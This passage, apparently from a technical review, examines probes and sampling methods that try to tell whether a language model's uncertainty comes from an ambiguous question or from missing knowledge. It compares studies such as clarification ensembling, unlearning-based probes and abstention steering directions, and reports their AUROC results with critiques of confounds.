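The other two columns are weaker evidence. The validation set had only 100 conflicting-evidence questions, and the last-layer probe's AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.63 across the five models, so the middle-layer score of 0.60 for Llama could easily be due to chance. These questions also differ from the ones in AmbigQA. People disagree about "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" because they weigh the evidence differently, not because the question omits a time or place.

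On TriviaQA, the middle-layer probe did no better than semantic entropy. Part of the reason may be the Qwen model's labels, which seem inconsistent with the paper's description. Llama answered 82.9% of all validation questions correctly, 85.7% of the clear ones and 79.9% of the ambiguous ones. Those figures are compatible only if about half of the questions are labelled "ambiguous", three times the 16% the paper states. The other four models' results imply the same proportion. With labels this uncertain, a low AUROC is weak evidence of what the hidden states contain.

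The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict ambiguity for use in their error predictor. With Llama, it reached 0.72 on AmbigQA, no better than the middle-layer probe, and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

### A probe for vague medical questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, report the highest scores, on medical questions. They took clear exam questions from three collections and had GPT-4o make each one vaguer by leaving out clinical details, replacing precise terms with general ones or introducing a mild contradiction. They used the originals and the rewrites as the two classes.

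The probe was linear and used the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. The researchers chose the best layer for each of four models, ranging from layer 9 in Qwen2.5-7B to layer 32, the last, in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probe on 960 examples from two of the collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and tested it on 5,029 new questions, each in both versions. Of these, 940 came from the third collection, MedExQA, which covers less common specialties.

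| Model | Probe, MedQA | Probe, MedMCQA | Probe, MedExQA | Semantic entropy, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.53–0.61 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.9997 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.45–0.62 |

Asking the models to rate the questions' clarity gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.83. Even with only 64 training examples, the probe did much better than the other methods.

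The two versions of each question seem to differ in more than ambiguity, although Liu and colleagues say that is the only difference. In their example, the clear version describes a pregnant woman with a burning sensation when urinating, and gives her age, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and examination results in 95 words. The vague version has 37 words and no numbers, and ends with "What is the best way to help her?" instead of the standard exam wording about the best treatment for the patient. GPT-4o wrote all of the vague questions and none of the clear ones. A probe could therefore tell clear questions from vague ones by length, the presence of measurements, exam phrasing or GPT-4o's style.

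The averaging problem does not apply here because this probe used a single token. But that token's hidden state still depends on all the tokens before it, so it could carry any of the same cues.

Two people checked 200 of the rewrites and accepted 96% as ambiguous, 97.5% as faithful to the original topic and 99% as fluent. This confirms that the rewrites are ambiguous, but it does not rule out other differences between the classes. The researchers also trained probes on one collection and tested them on another, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.9996. But all three collections went through the same rewriting process, so any cues introduced by GPT-4o would transfer as well.

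The study also reports that using the probe raised the models' accuracy by between 4.8 and 17.5 percentage points. When the probe flagged a vague question, the researchers replaced that question with the clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. However, this test contained only vague questions, so a system that always asked for clarification would have gained at least as many details without a probe. A useful test would also include clear questions and count unnecessary requests for clarification.

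### Controls for an ambiguity probe

In both studies that used rewrites, the clear question is usually the longer one. The simplest control is to vary length independently of clarity. "Who was the president in 1989?" and "Who was France's president in 1989?" have the same number of words and the same topic, but only the first lacks a country. Uninformative words can make the ambiguous question longer, as in "Who was the president in 1989, at the very end of that decade?" A probe that detects missing information should still give this question a high score, while one that measures length should give it a lower score.

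Matching questions by length in advance is safer than correcting for length afterwards. Sahoo and colleagues' probe recognised three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when they used regression to remove the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length from the hidden states. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the source also removed the label, which made much of the fall inevitable. Regressing out length could likewise remove information about ambiguity when nearly all the clear questions are longer. Matched questions have no length difference to remove, so a direction computed from matched pairs would also avoid this problem.

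Matching questions by topic would keep a probe from identifying ambiguous ones by subjects such as television or sport. Each ambiguous question needs an unambiguous counterpart on the same subject, preferably by the same writer, so that style doesn't indicate which is ambiguous. The probe would then have to do clearly better than a classifier trained only on the question text.

Good accuracy on matched questions would not show what the probe has learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) illustrate this problem outside language with a simulation. A linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network had about 100 units. One of the stronger tests they propose is to train the probe under one condition and test it under another. In their image experiments,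 they keep a scene's layout and change its visual style.

A probe for ambiguous questions should be tested on a kind of ambiguity it was not trained on. For example, a probe trained on missing times and places could be tested on names with two referents, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which was not made by deleting a year or country from a longer question. The test set should also include questions with several correct answers and clear questions that the model cannot answer. If the probe gave high scores to all of these, it would be detecting uncertainty in general. High scores only for questions like the Georgia one would mean that it was detecting a missing detail, and a system could then use it to decide when to ask the user for clarification.

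## Probes for missing knowledge, and how its signal compares with ambiguity

An ambiguity probe can explain only part of the variation in a model's answers. If the answers vary and the probe's score is low, the model may lack the knowledge, or the question may be clear but have several correct answers. A separate probe for missing knowledge could distinguish these two cases. Training one requires examples of uncertainty that more knowledge would have removed, which researchers have obtained from larger models, deliberate forgetting and pairs of answers.

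### Labels from a larger model

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, by comparing a small model with a much larger one. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be unsure of the next token in both cases, but a much larger model should be unsure only in the second. The paper therefore treated the small model's uncertainty as epistemic where the larger model was confident, and as roughly aleatoric where both were unsure.

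They ran pairs of models over the same text and compared the entropies of their next-token predictions. The main pairs matched the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's 2023 LLaMA model with the 30-billion and 65-billion versions. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model could not have memorised it.

The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could predict the larger model's entropy fairly well from the small model's alone. To prevent this, the researchers used only tokens on which the small model's entropy lay in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). One class contained the tokens on which the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and the other contained those on which it was in the same range as the small model's. They excluded tokens that fell between the two classes. They also balanced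 the classes and made each preceding token equally common in both, because some tokens, such as full stops, usually come before an unpredictable word.

The probe's input was a hidden state from a middle layer of the small model, so the larger model was only needed to make the labels. A linear probe did about as well as a small neural network. The table shows AUROCs for linear probes trained only on Wikipedia. The last column gives the score for the best threshold on the small model's own entropy.

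| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Computer code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange | Entropy threshold, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The LLaMA probes transferred to program code and multilingual parliamentary debates, which suggests that they did not rely mainly on phrases typical of Wikipedia. But the gap between the classes made the task easier than it would be in practice. When Ahdritz and colleagues replaced the gap with a single boundary at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%.

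A more basic problem is that the larger model also lacks some facts. If neither model has learned where an obscure person was born, both make uncertain predictions, and the birthplace gets the same label as the open-ended continuation of "Vänern is". So the probe learns to detect which facts a larger model would have picked up, and its training labels put the most obscure facts in the wrong class. The researchers acknowledge this, which is why they call the second class "aleatoric-like". The method also has no source of labels for the most capable model available.

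Uncertainty about the next token also differs from uncertainty about the answer, because much of it concerns wording, which semantic entropy ignores. The researchers noticed that the tokens on which only the larger model was confident tended to be dates, people and technical terms. A probe could score well by recognising that a specific fact comes next rather than a free choice of words. That cue would not help with a set of questions that all ask for facts, such as the *Frozen* and birthplace questions.

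The range of 2 to 3 bits also excludes the most familiar multi-answer questions. Reaching 2 bits requires at least four candidate answers. A question with two equally likely princesses as answers gives 1 bit, and the fire-triangle question, with three answers, gives 1.6. The scores in the table are therefore weak evidence about questions with two or three correct answers.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a larger model nor training. It measures how readily the small model copies a hint. They append one of the model's likely next tokens to the text as the hint, add an end-of-document marker, and then repeat the original text without the token. They do this for several candidate tokens and record the lowest entropy. A model that lacks a fact should adopt the hint, so its entropy should fall, but one example should make little difference to a model that has learned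 that many continuations are possible.

They first checked that a model can learn this behavior by training a small one on artificial questions. The first digit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or drawn at random each time. After training, the model adopted hints for questions with fixed answers, even when the hints were wrong, and ignored them for questions with random answers.

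On real text the method worked only moderately well. For LLaMA 7B, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's ordinary entropy. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when the 30B model served as the small model, and it was 0.53 or 0.54 with the Pythia models, which is close to chance. Leaving out the document marker lowered one LLaMA score from 0.68 to 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how the prompt presents the hint.

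### Making a model forget

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) create ignorance in the model artificially. They do this because capable models answer most available questions correctly, so a probe trained on those questions has few examples of uncertainty to learn from and tends to be overconfident on harder ones.

Hager and colleagues made a model unlearn the answers to 11,679 easy science questions by training it to make the right answers less likely. They did this in small steps so that the model's hidden states stayed close to the original ones. They then had the altered model answer 1,000 other easy questions, about half on science and half on common sense, and trained a linear probe to predict from its hidden states whether each answer was right. They applied this probe to the original model on much harder questions. A version that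 takes less compute replaces the unlearning with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model's attention layers while the researchers collect the probe's training data.

They tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPQA and the science and technical part of MMLU-Pro. For each model and question set, they trained one probe on the hidden state before the answer and another on the hidden state after it, for a total of twelve settings. The table also includes probes trained on AmbigQA's ambiguity labels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a right answer and the outcome, so lower is better.

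| Training data for the probe | Mean AUROC over 12 settings | Settings with a better Brier score than the ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, easy questions (ordinary probe) | 0.59 | – |
| Model after unlearning, easy questions | 0.57 | 10 |
| Model with dropout, easy questions | 0.59 | 11 |
| Original model, ambiguity labels | 0.55 | 8 |

Artificially inducing ignorance, through unlearning or dropout, made the probes less overconfident but no better at ranking answers, and separating ambiguity from ignorance is a ranking task. On GPQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary probe's predictions before the answer were off by an average of 73 percentage points. Unlearning reduced that error to 55 points, and dropout reduced it to 28.

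Some of the poor ranking was unavoidable. Llama got 25% of the GPQA questions right, the rate expected from guessing among four options, and no probe can predict which guesses will be correct. The choice of training questions may also have contributed. The model had unlearned science but not common sense, so a probe could predict some of the errors from the subject alone. It would then lower its confidence on all science questions, which helps calibration on a hard science test but not ranking. This can't be the whole explanation, because on an easy set of school science questions the unlearning probes were about as well calibrated as the ordinary ones in most cases.

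The ambiguity probes test whether a detector for ambiguity also detects ignorance. For probes that read the hidden state after the answer, training on ambiguity labels lowered the mean AUROC from 0.65 to 0.55. Hager and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are too dissimilar for a probe to transfer. They may be right, but the probes also moved from open search queries to multiple-choice science questions, and Srey and colleagues found that a change of format alone can make a probe perform considerably worse.

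Unlearning could provide a cleaner comparison than the one in this experiment. A researcher could record the model's hidden states for the same question before and after it unlearns the answer, keeping wording, length and topic identical. The probe might still detect the side effects of unlearning instead of the missing fact. Testing it on the original model's real knowledge gaps would show whether that had happened.

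### What a second answer reveals

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, get around the limits of single-answer distributions by training the model on questions that each come with two independent answers from an informed source. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second after seeing the first. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer. Peeking helps only if the student doesn't already know what the answers look like.

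Suppose a calibrated model gives Elsa 0.7 and Anna 0.3 on the *Frozen* question, and informed people really do divide in those proportions. It also gives Leeds 0.7 and Bradford 0.3 for the birthplace of an obscure person. The two questions differ only in the predictions for pairs:

| Two independent informed answers | *Frozen* question | Birthplace question |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa twice, or Leeds twice | 0.49 | 0.70 |
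| One of each | 0.42 | 0 |
| Anna twice, or Bradford twice | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Two informed people may name different princesses, but they won't give different birthplaces for the same person. The model should therefore raise its probability of a second Leeds from 0.7 to 1 if the first answer is Leeds, but keep its probability of a second Elsa at 0.7 if the first answer is Elsa. An ordinary model sampled twice would produce the *Frozen* column for both questions, because its samples are independent.

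Johnson and colleagues turn the comparison into a confidence score for an answer y:

confidence(y) = p(y) / p(y again, after seeing y)

Elsa gets 0.7 / 0.7 = 1, Leeds gets 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, and Bradford gets 0.3 / 1 = 0.3. The chance that a calibrated model gives an answer the informed source would never give is provably at most 1 minus the average confidence.

The score also handles cases that mix ambiguity with ignorance. For example, a question might ask for one child of someone who has two. If the model assigns equal probability to the children being Ann and Ben or Carl and Dora, each name has a probability of 0.25 and the semantic entropy is 1.39 nats. After an informed answer of "Ann", the second answer must be Ann or Ben, so the probability of another "Ann" rises to 0.5. The confidence is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, which is the probability that Ann is one of the children. Half of the entropy,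 0.69 nats, comes from the choice between two correct names, and the other half comes from ignorance of the family.

They tested the idea on a language model with 19 million parameters, trained from scratch on true statements about the digits of π. Early digits appeared more often than late ones, so the model learned only some of them. The statements varied in content as well as wording. For example, one might name the digit, and another might say only that it was even. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave a confidence of 0.53 that the digit was even and 0.28 that its name has five letters, close to the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 for a random digit. Other scores were less accurate. One statement that the digit was six got 0.29, when it should have been near 0.1.

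Statements selected by this score were false about as often as, or less often than, those selected by probability or by the size of their group of equivalent answers. Selecting by group size is close to the idea behind semantic entropy. However, the score sometimes rose above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 on a few malformed statements. The statements were also short sentences about ten digits, which are far simpler than ordinary questions.

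*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theory. Its example is a model that predicts a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. The scans that get this prediction may all be borderline, or half may clearly show such a bone and half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, both cases yield equal numbers of "yes" and "no", so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Two independent opinions per scan can, because the doctors disagree on half of the borderline scans and on none of the clear ones.

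For yes-or-no labels, the disagreement rate gives the aleatoric part directly if spread is measured as 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy. Two independent labels for the same case differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average spread within individual cases is twice the disagreement rate. In the *Frozen* example, pairs differ 42% of the time, so the aleatoric part is 0.84. The total spread is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3, also 0.84, so none of it comes from ignorance. In the birthplace example, pairs never differ, so all 0.84 comes from ignorance.

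Estimating entropy accurately requires more than two labels per case. Ahdritz and colleagues define a hierarchy in which a model must correctly predict groups of k labels, and they prove that the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty approaches the true value as k grows. This guarantee holds on average over all inputs that get the same prediction, not for each input separately. In their experiments on small photographs with at least 50 human labels each, the estimates became more accurate as the groups grew, with clear improvement beyond pairs.

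The main obstacle to applying the method to language models is data. Most questions come with one reference answer, and the amount of data needed grows steeply with the number of possible labels, which is enormous for free text. A larger model could supply the extra answers, but if it didn't know the birthplace, it might answer Leeds once and Bradford once, and both would look correct. The labels for knowable tokens had the same error. People who know the subject would be a safer source but would cost much more.

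### Ambiguity and missing knowledge in the same model

None of these experiments compared the internal signals for the two causes. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, did so in November 2026, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They used matched questions that differ in only one phrase:

| Cause | Question the model should answer | Question on which it should abstain |
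|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? |

Another language model, Kimi-K3, built the pairs from existing question sets. To make a question ambiguous, it removed a detail or substituted a name with several meanings. *Casino Royale*, for example, is the title of more than one film. To test for missing knowledge, it replaced a real name with a fictional one of the same type, such as *Starlight Reverie*.

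Itai and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of every question in 64 pairs for each cause. They averaged the states for each side, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This produced an ambiguity direction and a missing-knowledge direction at every layer. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting each direction while it answered 128 new pairs per cause. A judge model labelled each reply as an abstention or an answer, counting refusals and requests for clarification as abstentions.

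For both causes, adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect, and directions computed from unmatched question sets had weaker effects than those from matched sets. In one example, the model had confidently given a date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

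The most effective ambiguity direction, from layer 20, and the most effective missing-knowledge direction, from layer 19, had a cosine similarity of 0.163, which puts them about 81 degrees apart. Random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so the two directions are mostly different but overlap more than chance would explain.

The cosine is this low partly because averages over 64 pairs are noisy, and noise in either direction vector pulls the cosine towards zero. Comparing two ambiguity directions computed from separate halves of the pairs would show how large this effect is. If their cosine were only 0.5, the value of 0.163 would be weaker evidence that the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions differ.

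Although the two directions overlap little, steering along either one also affected whether the model abstained on the other kind of question. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, a fictional country, the model originally replied that no such country existed. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made it credit a real novelist. When asked who edits the *Canberra Times*, a question classed as ambiguous because it gives no date, the model originally declined to answer. Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction made it invent an editor.

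Itai and colleagues take these effects as evidence that the two directions share a component, which could represent uncertainty in general or a tendency to abstain for any reason. Both directions come from comparing questions that call for an answer with questions that don't, and the last token before the reply may already reflect which kind of reply is coming. Abstention can also mix ambiguity with missing knowledge. In the *Canberra Times* example, the model originally replied that it had no real-time data, so it was abstaining on an "ambiguous" question because it lacked knowledge.

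A second explanation is that unstable answers are easy to change. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that they gave consistently. Even a random direction with the same side effects on unrelated text raised abstention by up to 9 points on the unstable answers. If a model's answers are unstable on both ambiguous and unknown questions, steering towards abstention could affect both even if the direction measures neither kind of uncertainty.

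The two causes differed more clearly in how well the hidden states separated the questions. Itai and colleagues measured this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the variation within the groups. The ratio for missing knowledge rose in the middle layers to a peak of 1.15 at layer 23, while the ratio for ambiguity did not rise notably. They suggest that a fictional name is enough by itself to signal that the model should abstain, whereas ambiguity comes from a small change, such as a missing year, that leaves the rest of the question intact.

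This casts doubt on the accuracies above 90% for ambiguity probes on rewritten questions but doesn't directly contradict them. A trained probe can ignore directions in which hidden states vary for irrelevant reasons, while a comparison of averages doesn't. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that directions adjusted for such variation reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while plain differences between averages reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions were also closer to the plain difference than the best detection directions were. A direction that changes abstention may therefore not measure the underlying uncertainty well, and an ambiguity probe might perform better than the steering direction suggests.

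The strong signal for missing knowledge also needs careful interpretation, because fictional names are an easy form of ignorance to detect. The model may only need to detect that the name is unfamiliar. Invented names such as Pineworth and the Eco Tough-Guys, a fictional baseball team, may also be recognisable by their style. Questions about a real but obscure person are harder, and questions about a famous person are harder still when the name is familiar and only the birthday or birthplace is missing. Questions about fictional things also have no correct answer, so the best reply is to point out the false premise.

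The findings suggest that ambiguity and missing knowledge leave partly distinct traces, at least in the two small models tested, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, but they do not provide a working separator. The experiments measured abstention, not whether sampled answers varied, and included no clear questions with several correct answers. The test questions were also built by the same process as the training pairs. The matched test suggested for semantic entropy probes would also suit these two directions. In that test, a useful missing-knowledge direction would give high scores only to real knowledge gaps.

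## Sampling methods that split the two causes, and their use as training labels for probes

The label for a semantic entropy probe is computed from repeated answers to the same question, which cannot show why the answers vary. Several sampling methods add information by changing the question, the prompt or the model between answers. Most of them split the variation into a part that comes from the question and a part that comes from the model. Each part could serve as a separate training label.

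### Answering each reading separately

The best-known of these methods is input clarification ensembling, which Hou, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. One language model writes several clarifications of the question, each meant to settle on one reading. The target model then answers each clarified version several times, and all the answers go into one pool, grouped by meaning. The entropy of the pool splits into two parts:

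entropy of the pool = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within a clarification

The first part counts as ambiguity and the second as ignorance. Suppose a model knows when the American *Office* ended but is unsure about the British one, and answers each version ten times:

| Answer | "The American series" | "The British series" | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10 | 0 | 10 of 20 |
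| 2003 | 0 | 7 | 7 of 20 |
| 2004 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 20 |
| **Entropy** | 0 | 0.61 | **1.00** |

The average entropy within a clarification is 0.31 nats, which reflects the model's doubt about the British date. The remaining 0.69 nats come from disagreement between the two clarifications. This is exactly ln 2, the value for two equally weighted clarifications with no answer in common.

The pool contains the model's answers to the clarified questions, not to the original one. Given the original question, a model that always assumes the American series would answer 2013 every time, so its semantic entropy would be zero. Clarification makes it answer for the British version too, which reveals the ambiguity and corrects the misleadingly low labels that underspecified questions often get.

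Hou and colleagues tested the ambiguity part on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 as the target model. It separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, and 0.67 when a small Llama model fine-tuned for the task wrote them. Semantic entropy scored 0.55. With clarifications written by AmbigQA's annotators, the AUROC rose to 0.90. Part of that rise occurs because the same annotators decided which questions were ambiguous, but the rise also suggests that the generated clarifications miss much of the ambiguity.

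A clarifying model can list only the readings it knows about. If it has never learned that there is a British version of *The Office*, it will not write a clarification for that version, and the question will look clear. AmbigQA reports that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. On a second set, where the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous in obvious ways, the AUROC with generated clarifications was 0.81.

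The method also makes the opposite error, finding ambiguity in clear questions. These had an average ambiguity score of 0.28 in the AmbigQA test, against 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Some of that may be sampling noise. Suppose a model guesses uniformly among ten towns however the question is worded, and the method draws ten answers for each of ten rewordings. The true disagreement between rewordings is zero. But ten answers rarely include all ten towns, so the average entropy within a rewording is about 1.77 nats, while the entropy of all 100 answers pooled is about 2.26. The formula would give 0.49 nats of ambiguity for a clear question. Shuffling the answers among the rewordings, recalculating the disagreement and subtracting the result from the original score would remove most of this error.

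### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarification step but drops the all-or-nothing grouping. Its method, spectral uncertainty, uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector and gives every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. It arranges the similarities in a square matrix, divides them by the number of answers and computes the matrix's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. It then applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues as if they were probabilities, which gives the von Neumann entropy.

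Seven answers of "Leeds" and three of "Bradford", with a similarity of zero, would give eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3 and the usual entropy of 0.61 nats. Five answers of "Rome" and five of "Italy", with a similarity of 0.8, give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 if the two answers formed separate groups. The method should therefore be less likely to count differences in detail as uncertainty. But it could miss uncertainty about dates, since an embedding model may treat "2003" and "2004" as nearly the same answer.

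With Phi-4 as the target model, spectral uncertainty detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions better than clarification ensembling did, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.63. With Llama 4 Maverick, both methods scored about 0.60. Each score comes from only 200 questions and has a standard error of about 0.04. Walha and colleagues showed that total uncertainty predicts wrong answers well, but they did not test the ignorance part by itself.

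### What remains after clarification

Neither method works for multi-answer questions. No clarification can narrow the *Frozen* question. The model would split its answers 7 to 3 under every rewording, so the disagreement would be zero and all 0.61 nats would count as ignorance, as with the birthplace question. Tomov and colleagues make the same objection to clarification methods. Hou and colleagues partly anticipate it, since they treat the second part as an estimate of ignorance only if ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which reuses the split, adds that a generated clarification may leave some of the original ambiguity in place. The remaining ambiguity would also count as ignorance.

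*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) proves this objection formally. It applies the split to an ideal predictor, which assigns every answer its true probability under every reading. The second part is still above zero whenever a fully clarified question has more than one possible answer. It can't be ignorance in this case, because the predictor is already perfect.

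They therefore use three parts, and estimate them by giving the same clarifications to several models:

- specification uncertainty, the disagreement between clarifications within each model
- epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between models
- residual aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy that remains within one model and one clarification

Suppose two models both answer 2013 for the American *Office*, but one always gives 2003 for the British series and the other always gives 2004. The total uncertainty is 1.04 nats, of which 0.69 is specification uncertainty. The other 0.35 is epistemic, because the models disagree about the British date, and the residual is zero.

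The formula now correctly assigns the *Frozen* question's uncertainty to the residual part, but it can assign the birthplace question's uncertainty there too. If both models guess Leeds seven times and Bradford three times, they don't disagree, so all 0.61 nats are residual. The formula would detect ignorance only if the models disagreed, for example if one always said Leeds and the other always said Bradford.

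The experiments suggest that this happens often. Vashurin and colleagues measured how well each part predicted wrong answers on 830 AmbigQA questions that have only one reading, where most mistakes should come from missing knowledge. The residual part had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.81 across three ensembles, while the epistemic part had only 0.54 to 0.68. They see this as evidence that the residual part is useful. It also means that much of the models' ignorance was in the part that is supposed to be irreducible, mixed with the harmless variation that comes from questions with several valid answers.

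Specification uncertainty was the best of the three parts at detecting underspecified input, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67 on AmbigQA and 0.77 to 0.79 on passages from which the researchers had removed key information. The second test is less relevant to ambiguity because the removal left the question as clear as before but took away a fact the model needed to answer it, which is closer to a knowledge gap. The clarifying model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposed five ways to fill in the missing information, and the answers changed with them. The same thing could happen with the birthplace question if a clarifying model added facts, such as a guess about the person's nationality, instead of choosing between readings.

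### Testing whether earlier answers sway the model

Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 for questions with more than one correct answer. The method puts earlier answers into the prompt and measures how much they change the next one. If the model has learned both princesses' names, it should keep giving roughly the same mixture of answers after "Anna" is added to the prompt. If it has not learned a person's birthplace, adding "Bradford" should make it more likely to answer "Bradford". The reasoning is similar to that behind predicting pairs of answers, but iterative prompting doesn't require a specially trained model.

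That avoids the need for training but makes the method depend on how models treat their context. Tomov and colleagues consider its assumptions unrealistic, citing research on conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt contains. In their tests on multi-answer questions, iterative prompting was at most 0.05 better than plain semantic entropy, which was itself close to guessing.

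Underspecified questions would probably cause a different error. If the prompt for the *Office* question already contains "2003", a model that knows both dates can infer that the user means the British series and answer 2003. Its answers would then change as much as a guessing model's, although it has all the relevant knowledge.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Some methods paraphrase the question without choosing one interpretation. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) calculate three semantic entropies, each from five answers. For input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano paraphrases the question five times and the model answers each paraphrase once. For knowledge gaps, five versions of the model, each fine-tuned with a different random seed, answer the original question. For decoding randomness, one model answers the original question five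 times with random sampling. The paper acknowledges that the three scores overlap and do not add up to a total.

The scores measure less than their names suggest. The paper's own example, a question about which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993, is clear but gets an input ambiguity score of 0.72. A model with weak knowledge of musical history could easily change its answer when the question is reworded, so the score may well reflect ignorance. The *Frozen* and birthplace questions could both get a high score for decoding randomness, so that score would not help to separate them.

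Taparia and colleagues evaluated the scores only by how well they predicted errors on quiz questions and school maths problems, neither of which is labelled for ambiguity. On the quiz questions, the score for input ambiguity had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.76 for two models, and the score for decoding randomness had 0.73 and 0.64. The score for knowledge gaps was at chance (0.50) for both models. One likely reason is that the five versions share the same pretraining and so tend to make the same mistakes. A probe trained on that score would learn almost nothing about missing knowledge.

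*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness of paraphrasing. A language model has to interpret a question to rephrase it, so it may choose one reading and remove the ambiguity before it is measured. If all five paraphrases of the *Office* question mentioned the American series, the answers would agree. The objection applies less to clarification ensembling, which chooses readings deliberately and risks only leaving some out.

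Their alternative uses edits that require no understanding of the question. Fixed rules replace a word with a dictionary synonym, change "Who's" to "Who is" or "When" to "At what time", or begin the question with a phrase such as "Hey so". A second version uses the model's internal signals to find the words that most affect its output, and edits only those. Both versions pool the answers to the original and edited questions and measure how much the answers disagree.

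The method gives a single score that doesn't separate the two causes, and a model that is guessing may also change its answers after a small edit. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests of text questions by giving the model a passage with each question, so it needed to rely less on memory. On trivia questions without passages, the method would be more likely to confuse ignorance with ambiguity.

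The table compares the methods tested on AmbigQA's ambiguity labels. The last column gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for answers to the original question, without clarifications or edits.

| Method | Target model | AUROC | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification ensembling | GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Clarification ensembling | Phi-4 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Clarification ensembling | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.46 |
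| Spectral uncertainty | Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Spectral uncertainty | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Specification uncertainty | Gemma E2B ensemble | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Specification uncertainty | Gemma E4B ensemble | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Edits by rule / to important words | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Edits by rule / to important words | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Edits by rule / to important words | Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.56 |

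The studies used different samples of questions, so small differences between them mean little. Clarification helped in every case. The edits helped clearly only with the Qwen model. On two sets of questions about images, they reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 on one but only 0.56 to 0.64 on the other. Clarification therefore currently provides the best labels of this kind for underspecified questions.

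### Training a probe with two outputs

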